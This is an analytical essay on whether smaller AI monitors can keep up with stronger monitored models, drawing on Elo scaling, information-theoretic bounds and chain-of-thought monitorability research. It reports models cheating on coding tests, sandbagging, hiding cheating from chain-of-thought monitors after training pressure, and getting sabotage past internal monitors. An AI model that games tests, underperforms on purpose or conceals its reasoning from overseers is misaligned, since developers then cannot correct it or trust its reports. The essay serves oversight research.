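A catch rate can't exceed 100%, so on a fixed collection of bad runs, a small monitor and a large one should approach the same catch rate given enough compute. Anthropic's 52 real cases of agents overstepping their users' wishes are such a collection, because they do not get harder as new models come out. The rate both monitors approach may be below 100% if the transcripts leave out something they need.

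The theorem doesn't extend to a monitored model that is trying to avoid detection, because it covers measures that depend on one model's compute, and the catch rate then depends on the compute of both models. As the monitored model improves, it may hide its misbehaviour better. The catch rate stays the same if hiding improves as fast as the monitor's detection, and falls if hiding improves faster. The paper acknowledges that its framework can't handle rewards that depend on how competing models rank, and suggests win rates or Elo ratings where chance plays a part. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) similarly models oversight as a contest in which overseer and overseen have separate Elo ratings.

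If Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the Elo gap between two models depends on the ratio of their compute. As frontier compute increases, the gap stays constant for a monitor that uses a fixed fraction of it and grows for a monitor that uses a fixed amount of compute. How serious either gap would be depends on how many Elo points each tenfold increase in compute adds.

### An illustration from board games

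In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how playing strength grows with training compute in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens to connect their own sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing itself. Saved versions of these models then played each other, with 1,024 games for each pair. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points.

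Jones also gives a rule of thumb that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time (a slope of 500 implies 70%). The odds are also two-thirds in a much simpler game, where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. Jones speculates that Hex may work similarly, with each player drawing strategies from a pool in proportion to its compute.

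For a slope of s points per tenfold increase, a monitor with 1/r of its opponent's compute wins with probability

P(monitor wins) = 1 / (1 + r^(s/400))

With r = 10 and s = 500, the chance is 1/(1 + 10^1.25), or 5.3%. It is the same whether the two models have 10^24 and 10^25 operations or 10^26 and 10^27, even though the gap in loss is half as large in the second case.

A monitor on a fixed budget also benefits from better hardware and algorithms, so the ratio of the frontier model's compute to the monitor's grows only as fast as frontier spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. At Jones's slope of 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, the monitor falls another 500 × log10(3.5), or 272 points, behind each year.

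Hex is an unusually steep case. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero players on Connect Four and Pentago, and their results imply a gain of about 220 points per tenfold increase in training compute in both games. They could not explain the difference from Hex, but suggested that the type of game or the shape of the networks might be responsible. The figure for chess programs was 242, and Thompson and colleagues found 246 for Go, but those numbers refer to the compute a program uses while playing.

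More recent evidence is also closer to 220. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents on two single-player video games and counted a win for whichever agent scored higher on the same level. They found slopes of 241 and 224. Ratings also extrapolated to larger training runs much better than average scores did, which is some evidence that the straight line isn't peculiar to board games. But in one game the best model size did not rise steadily with compute, and Zheng and colleagues argue that some environments may have no such law.

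The table shows a monitor whose compute starts at a tenth of the monitored model's and then stays fixed. If the monitor's compute instead kept pace at a tenth, the first row would continue to apply.

| Years | Compute ratio | Monitor wins, 500 points per tenfold | Monitor wins, 220 points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5.3% | 22% |
| 1 | 35 | 1.2% | 12% |
| 2 | 123 | 0.2% | 7% |
| 3 | 429 | 0.05% | 3% |

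These percentages illustrate how the two budgets differ and are not estimates of real catch rates. They assume that equally capable models would each win half the time, but sabotage might be much easier to spot than to hide. If that gave the monitor a 400-point head start, a monitor with a tenth of the compute would win 36% of the time on the steeper slope and 74% on the gentler one. A monitor with a fixed fraction of frontier compute would keep the head start, but one with a fixed amount would lose it as frontier spending grew, in about a year and a half on the steeper slope and a little over three years on the gentler one.

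Elo ratings also assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Jones notes that this makes them useless for rock-paper-scissors. A monitored model that has found one monitor's blind spot could beat that monitor far more often than the ratings predict. Hex also has no equivalent of a false positive rate.

The gap stays constant at a fixed fraction of compute only if both models gain equally from new algorithms. In their study of algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that switching from OpenAI's 2020 advice on model size to Chinchilla's brought larger efficiency gains to the largest training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them. If such changes turned a tenfold ratio in training compute into a twentyfold ratio in effective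 compute, the monitor's chance on the steeper slope would fall from 5.3% to 2.3%.

Jones also measured how well extra search during play can make up for less training. On the 9×9 Hex board, a model trained with ten times the compute could play as well with about one-fifteenth of the search, so a monitor with a tenth of the training might have to use about 15 times as much compute on each check to match the model it monitors. However, the gains from extra search eventually level off, and the monitored model may be able to use more compute too.

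The gap in Hex also disappears once both players play perfectly, because ratings can't rise any further. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so the largest board a player can play perfectly with a tenth of the compute is only one or two sizes smaller. If spotting sabotage in a short script is like playing on a small board, a modest monitor may already be close to perfect at it. But agents take on longer and more complicated work as they improve, which is more like moving to a bigger board.

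### Checks that are not contests

The board-game calculation applies only when the monitored model is trying to get past the monitor. Many of the problems monitors catch are honest mistakes, such as deleting the wrong branches, and these don't become harder to see as the agent improves.

Pilz, Heim and Brown had already drawn a similar distinction in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They expected leading developers to keep their advantage in zero-sum competition, where even a small lead can be worth a lot, and smaller developers to catch up where performance has a practical ceiling. In one of their examples, which is close to monitoring, a weak language model used as a content filter may already detect most harmful phrases, so a better model would add little.

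A fixed level of skill also gets cheaper to reach. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If recognising some kind of harm takes a fixed amount of effective compute, and the frontier's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, a monitor with a tenth of the frontier's compute reaches that amount less than eleven months after the frontier does. A monitor on a fixed budget also reaches it, but if both started together and the frontier needed five years, the monitor would need nearly ten.

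*Two AI Metrics Diverged* supports this reply in its discussion of dangerous capabilities. For some of them, such as automating a phishing campaign, most of the harm may become possible once a model crosses a fixed threshold, after which further improvement matters much less. Detection may have thresholds too. A monitor that can reliably tell when a command sends passwords to an outside address doesn't need to get better at that task each time the agent improves at mathematics.

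Which kind of measure applies can depend on how a developer uses the monitor. The paper compares two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the code after every few hours' worth of work and wants each piece to be correct, so the measure that matters has a ceiling of 100%. The other wants the agent to complete the longest possible task without help, and always benefits from a stronger model. A monitor that checks one command at a time is like the first engineer, while one that has to judge a month-long project as a whole is closer to the second. Splitting the project into short pieces would make each check easier, but a model acting in bad faith could spread sabotage over several pieces that each look harmless.

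The harm from each missed case may grow even if the checks stay the same. In the paper's example, the share of misbehaviour on a test is ε and the harm from each instance grows by a factor g every year, so expected harm after t years is ε·g^t. The same calculation applies to a monitor's misses. If its miss rate on some fixed kind of error falls in line with reducible loss, a monitor at a fixed fraction of frontier compute misses about a third fewer cases each year. Expected harm still rises if the damage from each miss grows by more than about 50% a year, as it might if developers give agents more access and responsibility. For a monitor on a fixed budget, whose misses fall by only a fifth a year, expected harm rises if the damage from each miss grows by more than about 24% a year.

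## The view that a monitor's information matters more than its size

On the third view, monitors fail mainly because they lack evidence or instructions. More training compute can't supply evidence that a transcript leaves out, and telling a monitor what to look for takes almost no compute. The first two views both assume that a monitor misses misbehaviour because it isn't capable enough, and they disagree about how much less capable a monitor is when it is trained with less compute.

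### A limit on every monitor

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, supports this view with an example in which the monitor may have no evidence to judge from. An AI service has many customers, and a bug sometimes makes it show one customer another's private data. The monitor reads one transcript, in which a user asks for their delivery address and the assistant gives one. If the address looks plausible, the transcript doesn't show whose it is. To find out, someone has to run the same request again with a different customer's data on the system and see whether the answer changes.

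Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, may raise the same difficulty. Identifying it requires comparing the model's performance with how it would otherwise have done, and a transcript of the test shows only the actual performance. Xu offers this as an analogy and did not test it.

Xu scores monitors by *balanced accuracy* (BA), the average of a monitor's catch rate and the share of innocent transcripts it approves. A monitor that guesses, or always gives the same verdict, scores 50%. The best possible score depends on how different bad and innocent transcripts look. *Total variation distance* (TV) measures that difference as the largest gap between how often any feature, or combination of features, appears in the two kinds of transcript.

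Suppose an odd phrase appears in 40% of bad transcripts and 10% of innocent ones, and the two kinds are otherwise alike. TV is then 0.3. The best a monitor can do is flag every transcript with the phrase. It catches 40% of the bad ones and approves 90% of the innocent ones, so its balanced accuracy is 65%. In general,

BA ≤ ½ + ½·TV

If a monitor approves a share a0 of innocent transcripts and a share a1 of bad ones, its balanced accuracy is ½ + ½(a0 − a1). TV is by definition the largest possible value of a0 − a1, so balanced accuracy can't exceed ½ + ½TV. This bound is a classical result and holds for any monitor that reads a single transcript. When TV is 0, even a monitor with a hundred times the agent's training compute scores 50%.

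Xu splits a monitor's shortfall from a perfect score into three parts:

1 − BA = (½ − ½·TV) + ½·(TV − TV_H) + (½ + ½·TV_H − BA)

The first part is irreducible. The second is missing knowledge, where TV_H is the largest difference a monitor could exploit with its background knowledge. The third is *utilisation*, meaning evidence the monitor could have used but didn't. In the example of the odd phrase, every monitor loses at least 35 points. One that can't recognise the phrase, perhaps because it never learned the language, scores 50% and loses another 15 points to missing knowledge. A monitor that could recognise the phrase but doesn't check for it also scores 50%, and its extra 15 points count as utilisation.

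Of the three parts, only the irreducible one is certain not to shrink with more compute. Training a larger monitor might well reduce the other two.

### What nine monitors missed

To see how close real monitors come to the limit, Xu built transcripts with a known TV. They covered 40 kinds of personal data, each with four interchangeable values. In some leaks, the wrong value was one of the same four, which made the leak impossible to spot. In others, it came from a different kind of data, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. TV equals the share of leaks of this second type.

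When every leak was impossible to spot, nine language models scored about 50%, the best possible score. When every leak was a mismatch, they averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. A 20-line program that checked whether the value was on the right list scored 100%. Even a weak language model can distinguish a blood type from an address, so Xu attributes the whole 39-point shortfall to poor utilisation of information the models already had.

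Xu then told seven of the models to check whether the value was the right kind for the field. Their average score rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap to 100%. The instruction made no difference on the impossible leaks, as the bound requires.

In another experiment, the models tried to detect the impossible leaks with extra evidence, a rule for comparing it, or both.

| What the monitor had | Balanced accuracy without the rule | With the rule |
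|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A second run of the same request | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The user's true stored value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

With only one transcript, the rule required the monitor to imagine the second run and compare the two. The imagined value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, mainly because the models tended to repeat the value they had just read. Extra reasoning could not replace the missing run. But models that had been guessing reached 90% or more with the right evidence and an explicit rule, without being made larger. Similarly, a small proof checker can verify a long proof if every step is written out.

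The evidence that size doesn't matter is much weaker. Xu found no ordering by capability among the nine models, with a rank correlation of 0.15. But with so few models, a rough 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.75, so capable monitors could still have a strong advantage. The most capable models tested, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2024 and 2025, and they had to give their verdicts within 40 tokens, which left little room to reason. A current model that reasons first might think to check the type of value without being prompted, which would be a gain from capability. Xu also leaves the last 16.2 points unexplained and accepts that capability may account for them.

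In practice, someone also has to know what to compare. When leaks could also appear in passing remarks elsewhere in the answer, monitors that compared only the requested value caught 1.4% of the leaks in those remarks. Monitors that compared everything caught 90.4% of them but flagged 75.7% of innocent traffic, because a language model rarely words an answer the same way twice.

The remedy also didn't work equally well for every monitor. Xu repeated the experiment with sycophancy, where a model agrees with whatever opinion the user has expressed. Monitors given a second run and a comparison rule averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o-mini, which had scored in the high nineties on data leaks, did no better than chance on sycophancy, so developers still have to test each monitor on each kind of problem.

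### What written reasoning adds

Most misbehaviour leaves some evidence in a transcript. The most useful addition to what a monitor sees is often the monitored model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes how OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger model during its training. The monitored model was better at hard reasoning tasks than o3-mini, which was a much better programmer than GPT-4o.

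The stronger model was supposed to write code that passed a set of tests. It found two ways to cheat on almost any task, one that ended the program before all the tests had run and one that skipped the tests. GPT-4o caught 95% of these cheats when it could read the chain of thought along with the actions and outputs, and 60% when it could read only the actions and outputs. When the model cheated by ending the program early, GPT-4o caught 93% of cases with the chain of thought and 40% without it. Its flags were about as accurate either way (77% were correct with the chain of thought and 81% without), so it did not catch more cheats by flagging indiscriminately.

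OpenAI later confirmed the cheats with a simple text search, which, like Xu's 20-line program, was easy to write once somebody knew what to look for. GPT-4o had only a general instruction to look for cheating on tests, and the written reasoning seems to have made up for much of the missing detail.

This is probably the best-known evidence that a weaker model can monitor a stronger one, but it has two important limits. The monitored model stated its intentions openly, so GPT-4o didn't have to see through any deception. Size also mattered, since GPT-4o-mini caught some cheating from the same kind of evidence, but much less than GPT-4o.

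OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which summarises the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, extends the comparison to 13 evaluations. It defines *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to predict a property of interest about a model's behaviour. The evaluations are of three kinds. An intervention evaluation changes the model's situation, for example by adding a hint to a question, and tests whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. In a process evaluation, the problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor must identify which steps the model took. In an outcome-property evaluation, the monitor must predict something that testers can check, such as whether the model cheated.

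The main score multiplies the catch rate (the true positive rate, TPR) by the share of innocent cases that the monitor correctly passes (the true negative rate, TNR):

score = TPR × TNR

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. The score is a poor guide for a developer that can tolerate only a few false alarms. A monitor that catches 95% of bad runs and wrongly flags 10% of innocent ones scores 0.86, while one that catches 80% and wrongly flags 1% scores 0.79. If misbehaviour is rare, the second monitor might be the only usable one.

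In almost every setting OpenAI studied, monitors did substantially better when they could read the model's chain of thought than when they saw only its actions and outputs. Models that reasoned for longer also tended to be easier to monitor.

Weaknesses in these evaluations make small differences hard to interpret. For example, suppose a model chooses answer B 30% of the time without a hint and 60% with it. The hint accounts for half of the B answers, but nobody can tell which half. The monitor therefore gets full credit if it flags at least half of them as influenced by the hint, even if it picks the wrong ones.

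If the hint has little effect, chance can dominate the score. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified this problem as the cause of an apparent fall in monitorability late in one training run. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the evaluation was measuring noise. They now use one set of samples to select questions and another to calculate the score. But the selected questions differ from one model to the next, so the test may not be quite the same for each.

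The intervention and process evaluations also measure how well a model explains itself, which is only indirectly related to catching misbehaviour. The outcome-property evaluations are closer to the real task, but their labels can be wrong. One of them sets supposedly impossible coding problems, which require a program far shorter or faster than a known solution. The known solution may be far from the best possible, so a capable model sometimes meets the limit honestly and the evaluation labels this as cheating.

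### Size on both sides of the check

OpenAI also tested how the size of the monitored model affects monitoring. It trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100 and ran each one with different amounts of reasoning. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. Choosing the smaller model requires extra computing or slightly lowers ability, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a monitorability tax.

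Developers usually think of narrowing the compute ratio by making the monitor larger, but they could also make the monitored model smaller, which would make its reasoning easier to read. The evidence for this tradeoff is preliminary because OpenAI trained each model only once, the medium-sized model's results were noticeably out of line with the rest, and the ability tests closely resembled the training tasks.

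When OpenAI had many different monitors watch the same model, GPT-5 Thinking, the larger and more capable ones generally did better. This counts against the view that only a monitor's information matters.

Monitors that could reason also performed better when they had more time to think. With o4-mini as the monitored model, extra thinking time raised performance faster for monitors that could read its chain of thought than for those that saw only its actions and answers. A small monitor can therefore make up for some of its weakness by thinking longer, especially when it has informative evidence. Xu's imagined second runs are the extreme case, where the evidence was missing and thinking about it did not help.

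A monitor's size also affects how much information it can get from a transcript. Guan and colleagues point out that a chain of thought needn't be complete to be useful, because the monitor can fill in what it already knows. A model doing long multiplication can leave out that 2 × 2 = 4, and any monitor that knows this can still follow. A much weaker monitor shares less of the model's knowledge, so it needs more of the reasoning spelled out. A monitor with a tenth of the model's compute may be able to follow a transcript that one with a thousandth can't.

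Developers can sometimes get more evidence by asking a model follow-up questions. OpenAI tried this after a model had answered, asking, for example, whether it had done anything "sketchy", and gave the monitor the resulting reasoning. This improved monitoring, especially when the original reasoning was short. It helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the follow-up question, which suggests that the models' reasoning revealed more than their replies. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary, but the method is attractive for a small monitor because a developer can use it only on suspicious cases.

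### Whether readable reasoning will last

All of this depends on models continuing to write down useful information. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for monitoring to work. The model must need its chain of thought for complex reasoning, the text must be readable, and it must reflect the computation that produced the answer. The monitor must catch the harmful behaviour, and reading the reasoning must work better than watching actions alone. Most of these conditions depend more on the monitored model than on the monitor.

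Training can make a model's chain of thought less useful to a monitor. Baker and colleagues rewarded a model for passing coding tests without triggering a monitor that read its chain of thought. At first the model cheated less. With more training, it still cheated at a significant rate but stopped mentioning it, and the monitor's catch rate fell almost to zero. OpenAI has since said that it aims not to put strong training pressure on its models' reasoning, but weaker pressures are harder to avoid. For example, a developer that rewards short answers to save money may teach a model to write down less of its reasoning.

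Scale might have a similar effect even without such pressure. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it may need to write less to solve the same problem. If so, growth in frontier compute would weaken monitoring by giving the monitor less evidence as well as by widening the capability gap.

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, found the opposite on one task. Xin asked 25 open models to track four letters as they swapped places among four boxes, and the models wrote down the full arrangement after each swap. Xin then replaced one written arrangement with a wrong one and let the model continue. If the final answer followed from the wrong arrangement, the model was relying on the written arrangement.

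In the Qwen3 family, answers followed the altered step 16% to 18% of the time in models with 0.6 billion parameters and 97% to 100% of the time in models with 14 billion. Part of the increase came from larger models being better at the puzzle, but reliance still rose with size when Xin counted only problems where the model's own steps had been correct. Without written steps, even the largest models did no better than chance on puzzles with four or more swaps.

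This is encouraging for monitoring hard, step-by-step work. But 14 billion parameters is small by frontier standards, and the experiment used one artificial puzzle with the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning switched off. The results also give reason for concern, because with only two swaps, the share of puzzles that the standard Qwen3 models solved without writing anything rose from 9% to 58% as the models grew. Xin suggests that this is why earlier researchers often found larger models relying less on their written steps, since the tasks in those studies may have been easy enough to solve internally. As models improve, they will be able to solve more tasks without writing out the steps.

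A monitor may be unable to use a model's chain of thought even when the model needs it to complete the task. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) demonstrates such failures in four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families.

Until recently, the evidence from frontier models was mostly reassuring. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) rated several of them on whether a human could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. The models did well on both, but the ratings measure how models reason by default and are weak evidence about a model that is trying to hide something.

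Models also seemed bad at hiding things in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about how to reason, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell with longer reasoning and with more reinforcement learning. OpenAI concluded that this kind of control was unlikely to be a major risk at the time.

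GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has made that conclusion out of date. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, has more control over its chain of thought, and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. Forkast, a news site, reports a controllability score of 60.9% for Astra, up from 16.1% for Sol. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could sandbag undetected and sometimes get certain kinds of sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

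Shorter reasoning alone doesn't explain the decline. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra was significantly less monitorable than Sol across most output lengths. Some news reports attribute the change to a design that lets the model reason more internally, but Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not firmly confirmed this. Google DeepMind has also described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

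Astra's results don't mean that chains of thought have become useless. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits Xin's results, in which models could solve only the shortest puzzles without written steps. Astra also broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

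Greater control over its reasoning also doesn't necessarily make a model harder to monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compares control and monitorability across 12 models and finds that their relationship depends on the kind of control tested and the monitorability evaluation used. But developers can no longer assume that a frontier model can't keep its plans out of its reasoning. A larger monitor won't find the decisive evidence if Astra leaves it out of everything the monitor reads.

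### Training models to be easier to monitor

If training can make reasoning less informative, it might also make it more so. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that helps to predict what they go on to do. For each prompt x, a model produces several chains of thought, z, each followed by an output, o. The reward for the i-th pair is

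r_i = (1/|o_i|) · [log P(o_i | x, z_i) − log(average over k of P(o_i | x, z_k))]

where |o_i| is the length of the output. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2 on average across all the chains, the bracket is log 4, or about 1.39. If the output is equally likely whichever chain comes before it, the reasoning says nothing specific about it and the reward is zero.

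A model could exploit this reward by inventing a private code that predicts its outputs but means nothing to a reader. To discourage this, the method also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought. The reward doesn't involve a monitor, so the model gets no direct practice at fooling one.

In one experiment, the team applied the method to a small model that they had trained to cheat on coding tests and conceal it. At first, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught 1.4% of the cheats. After the training, it caught 37.4%, while its false positive rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The model also cheated less often, in 27% of cases instead of 86%. Training that only rewarded longer reasoning raised the catch rate to 3.9%. In another experiment, a customer-service model had learned to deny product defects and hide its reasons. The method raised the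 catch rate from 39.5% to 93.1%, and the model denied defects less than half as often.

The team also trained ordinary models that had not learned to hide anything. Two monitors then read part of a model's reasoning and predicted whether its final response to a harmful request would be safe. The monitors' results, given as balanced accuracies, allow a rough comparison between improving the evidence and changing the monitor.

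| Test set | GPT-4.1-nano, original reasoning | GPT-4.1-nano, after training | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, original reasoning | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 60.5% | 70.2% | 63.8% | 74.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 64.1% | 67.4% | 68.1% | 73.4% |
| SORRY-Bench | 61.3% | 66.1% | 64.5% | 69.8% |

With the original reasoning, replacing GPT-4.1-nano with the Qwen model, the better monitor, added three or four points. Training the monitored model added three to eleven points, depending on the monitor and the test. On two of the three test sets, GPT-4.1-nano did better with the improved reasoning than the Qwen model did with the original. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4.1-nano, so the comparison can't show how large a compute ratio better evidence could offset. A bigger difference between the monitors might have outweighed the effect of training.

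Anwar and colleagues also distinguish three ways monitoring can fail, which roughly match Xu's three parts. The reasoning may lack the necessary information, the monitor may not understand the reasoning, or the monitor may understand it and still reach the wrong verdict. Their training addresses missing information, whereas a more capable monitor would mainly help with understanding and judgement. A developer with a small monitor may need both, because more informative reasoning is useful only if the monitor can follow it.

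It is unclear whether the method would work on a model like Astra. The largest model in these experiments had 120 billion parameters, and extending the method to agents that take many steps would take a lot of compute, because it involves scoring many alternative continuations. Anwar and colleagues also leave open whether the gains would persist after further training or under deliberate attempts at evasion.

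## How much capability is lost by using less compute

Better evidence helps a monitor only if the monitor can understand it, so it still matters how much ability a monitor loses by being trained with less compute. The best measurements suggest that a model trained with a tenth as much compute as another is behind it by about eight months of frontier progress, and can complete tasks roughly a quarter to a third as long. These averages come from model families that are now old, and individual models differ widely from them.

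### Many tests, one scale

A single test can only compare models of similar ability, because weak models fail nearly all of it and strong ones pass nearly all of it. To get round this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave every model a capability c, gave every test a difficulty d and a steepness s, and assumed that

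score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s·(c − d)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues searched for the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduced all the scores. Because the models took overlapping sets of tests, the method can compare two models that never took the same test. On the resulting scale, WinoGrande (a test of common sense) has a difficulty of zero, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

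The fit used no information about compute, so any link between compute and capability comes from the data. Ho and colleagues looked for one in three generations of Meta's Llama models, each made by a single recipe in four sizes. Within a generation, capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, F:

c = k · ln F + b

The slope k averaged 0.168, so a model with a tenth of the compute scores 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units, lower. That is a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If the monitored model were GPT-5, a monitor 0.39 units lower would be level with Claude Opus 4. The frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, so 0.39 units is about eight and a half months of progress. The slope is uncertain, though. It was 0.20 for Llama 2, which would make the gap ten months, and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, which would make it six.

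Because capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, a monitor with a fixed fraction of the frontier model's compute stays the same distance behind it in capability at every scale, even though the gap in loss shrinks.

### The cost in length of task

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured the effect of compute on time horizon more directly. They used two families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and found that

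log(time horizon) = constant + 0.454 · log(training compute)

Ten times the compute therefore goes with a time horizon 2.8 times as long (10^0.454). The capability scale gives a second estimate, because Ho and colleagues found that it predicts time horizon well (R² = 0.85). By their formula, an increase of 0.39 units multiplies the time horizon by 4.2. Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from the choice of models, since the slope for Llama 3.1 alone also gives 2.8.

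The table applies these estimates to a monitored model with a 40-hour time horizon. The last row uses the simple model in which errors are proportional to reducible loss and one error ruins the task.

| Basis | Ratio of time horizons, tenfold compute ratio | Monitor with a tenth of the compute | Monitor with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2.8 | 14 hours | 4.9 hours |
| Ho and colleagues, average slope | 4.2 | 9.6 hours | 2.3 hours |
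| Ho and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | 2.8 | 14 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Ho and colleagues, Llama 2 | 5.5 | 7.3 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Errors proportional to reducible loss | 1.4 | 28 hours | 20 hours |

Every measured ratio is at least twice the ratio predicted from loss alone. One likely reason is that long tasks require skills the smaller model lacks entirely, so it does worse than a slightly higher error rate would suggest.

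The direct estimate rests on 30 data points. Most of its time horizons are inferred from scores on other tests, and those measured on METR's own tasks were measured less carefully than is usual for METR. The line also levels off at the top. Whitfill and colleagues suggest that this is partly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest model had relatively little data for its size. Correcting for that improved the fit, but a curve that flattens still fitted slightly better than a straight line. If the flattening is real, using a tenth of the compute shortens the time horizon by a smaller factor at larger scales, which would support the optimistic view. If it isn't, that factor stays at 2.8 and the gap in hours keeps growing.

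### Leading the field and reaching a fixed score

Compute explains most of what puts a model at the frontier. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on the MMLU-Pro exam. They measured scores in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which removes much of the distortion caused by capping scores at 100%. They split each model's score into contributions from training compute, methods shared across the field, the developer's own methods, and whatever was left.

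Compute accounted for 77% of the score of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the earliest period, and 88% of the score of GPT-4.5, the best in the latest. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute, which alone would have raised the score by more than the actual increase. The compute figures for proprietary models are outside estimates, but the pattern held when Mertens and colleagues excluded those models.

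Below the frontier, the compute needed to reach a given score fell quickly. In early 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to score 15% (after a correction for guessing) was a Google model trained with 10^23.1 operations. By the end of the period the data covers, it was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, trained with 10^21.4 operations, a 50-fold reduction.

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ widely. Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5-fold a year, and Ho and colleagues get about sixfold, with a range from 1 to 50. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates specifically how quickly the compute needed for an already achieved capability falls, and gets a median of 16-fold a year and an average near 60-fold. A developer could match today's agent with a tenth of its compute in 22 months at 3.5-fold a year, 15 months at sixfold, or about seven months at 60-fold,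 but will be running a newer agent by then.

Across all 809 models, ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log-odds. If the monitored model scores 80%, a monitor with a tenth of the compute should score about 65%. But among the major developers' models, the slope was 1.10 for the smaller half and only 0.47 for the larger half. The monitor would score 57% using the first slope and 71% using the second. The flatter slope among larger models is at best suggestive evidence of diminishing returns in ability itself, because errors in the estimated compute of large proprietary models would also flatten it.

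The ratio of two models' training compute is little help in predicting how their capabilities compare. Even after allowing for release date and developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times more compute than a model at the 90th percentile to perform as well. A developer's small model can therefore outperform a larger but less efficient model from the same developer. Some of that spread comes from models specialised for other tasks, but a tenfold difference in compute is still well within it. A developer has to test a monitor's ability instead of inferring it from training compute.

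### Why size and ability come apart

Distillation accounts for some of the apparent efficiency of small models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the smaller model to imitate the original. The 10^21.4 operations cover only that training. Nvidia had trained the original on 8 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10^23 operations by the formula Mertens and colleagues use. Minitron took more compute than the Google model it replaced if the original's training is included.

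A developer that already has a large model can distill a small one from it with little extra compute. But the compute ratio between the two then no longer predicts the capability gap, so Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of algorithmic progress. Their ratings put OpenAI's o4-mini only 0.04 units below the larger o3, the gap a compute ratio of 1.3 would normally produce. GPT-4o-mini was 0.11 units below GPT-4o, equivalent to a ratio of 1.9, although OpenAI charged less than a tenth as much for it. A distilled monitor also learns from the model it may have to check, which is a drawback if the developer doesn't trust that model.

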